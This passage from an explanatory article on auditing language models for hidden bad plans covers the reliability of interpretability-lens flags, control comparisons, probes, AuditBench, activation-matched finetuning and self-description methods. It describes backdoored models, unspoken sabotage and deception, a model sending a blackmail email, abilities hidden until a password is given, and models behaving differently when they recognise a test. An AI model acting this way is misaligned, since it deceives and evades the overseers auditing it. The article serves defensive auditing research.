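| Bad plan without one | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| No bad plan | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All transcripts | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Of the 80 flagged transcripts, 35 involve a bad plan, so a flag raises the probability of a bad plan from 10% to about 44%. Of the 920 unflagged transcripts, 65 involve one, so the absence of a flag lowers the probability only to about 7%. The absence of a flag is weaker evidence because it is about two thirds as likely with a bad plan as without one (65% against 95%), while a flag is seven times as likely (35% against 5%).

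A better lens for words wouldn't help much. Even if it detected every plan with a one-token name, it would still miss 45 of the plans without one. The probability that a plan exists when the readout shows none would then be 45 in 900, or 5%.

Reading more transcripts of the same model may not help either. If the misses were independent, ten readings that showed no plan would lower the probability of a plan from 10% to about 0.25%. But if the lens misses a plan because no token matches it, the tenth reading will miss it for the same reason as the first, and the probability could stay close to 7%.

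The value of a flag depends heavily on how common bad plans are. If only one transcript in 1,000 involved a bad plan, a flag from the same lens would raise the probability of one from 0.1% to about 0.7%. That increase might make flags useful for choosing which transcripts to examine, but it wouldn't justify accusing a model.

### Choosing the next check

When a readout flags a word, the easiest check is often a comparison. An auditor can remove the reason for suspicion from the prompt while keeping its topic, or run the same prompt on a model without the suspected behaviour. If the word still appears, it probably just reflects the text of the prompt. For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent detections were false.

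If the word passes that comparison, ablating or swapping it can show whether the model uses it. This works only if the auditor measures an action, such as whether the model sends the blackmail email, and also edits unrelated directions as a control. Even then, an auditor can use these interventions only to test a suspicion that someone already has.

Probes can cover concepts without a one-token name, because the researcher chooses the property and supplies examples of it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model doesn't put into words. In the made-up example, suppose a probe detects half of the bad plans, whether or not they have names, and has a false alarm rate of 5%. If its errors are independent of the lens's, then when the lens shows no sign of a bad plan, a flag from the probe would raise the probability of one from 7% to 43%, and no flag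 would lower it to about 4%. Finding the right examples is difficult. Four of Donnelly and colleagues' probes came from prompts that explicitly described either a test or real use, and none reliably predicted the § symbol.

Neither probes nor lenses help much with a behaviour that isn't active, so the auditor also has to look for prompts that activate it. Anthropic's *AuditBench* compares 13 sets of tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The most effective tools overall used a second model to write many varied prompts for the audited model, without examining its internals. Tools that read the model's internals helped mainly on easier cases, and the auditing agent often failed to make use of accurate evidence.

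Searching for rare triggers takes a lot of effort, but an auditor may not need the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to match the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. The reference model never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models' activations differ sharply on prompts that trigger it and on prompts with a similar meaning. A little extra training can also expose some hidden abilities. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which such training revealed abilities that models had otherwise shown only when given a password.

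An auditor can also train the model to describe its own hidden behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński's method produced some correct descriptions for all seven behaviours they tested, but 29% of its answers described a behaviour that the model didn't have, compared with 59% for an earlier method. Even when the model described the behaviour correctly, it often made up the trigger. These descriptions therefore need the same checks as a word in a readout. The most direct check is to try the described trigger and see what the model does.

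A behavioural test can still mislead if the model recognises it as a test, and even an unreliable lens can help auditors check for this. If "fake" appears in the readout during an evaluation that the model passes, the auditor can rewrite the scenario to look more like real use and run it again. Gurnee and colleagues compared original and rewritten prompts for eleven evaluations. The rewrites lowered the average J-lens score for test awareness on all eleven, although the change could have been due to chance on three. If the model also behaves worse on the rewritten version, it passed the original partly because it was responding to being tested.
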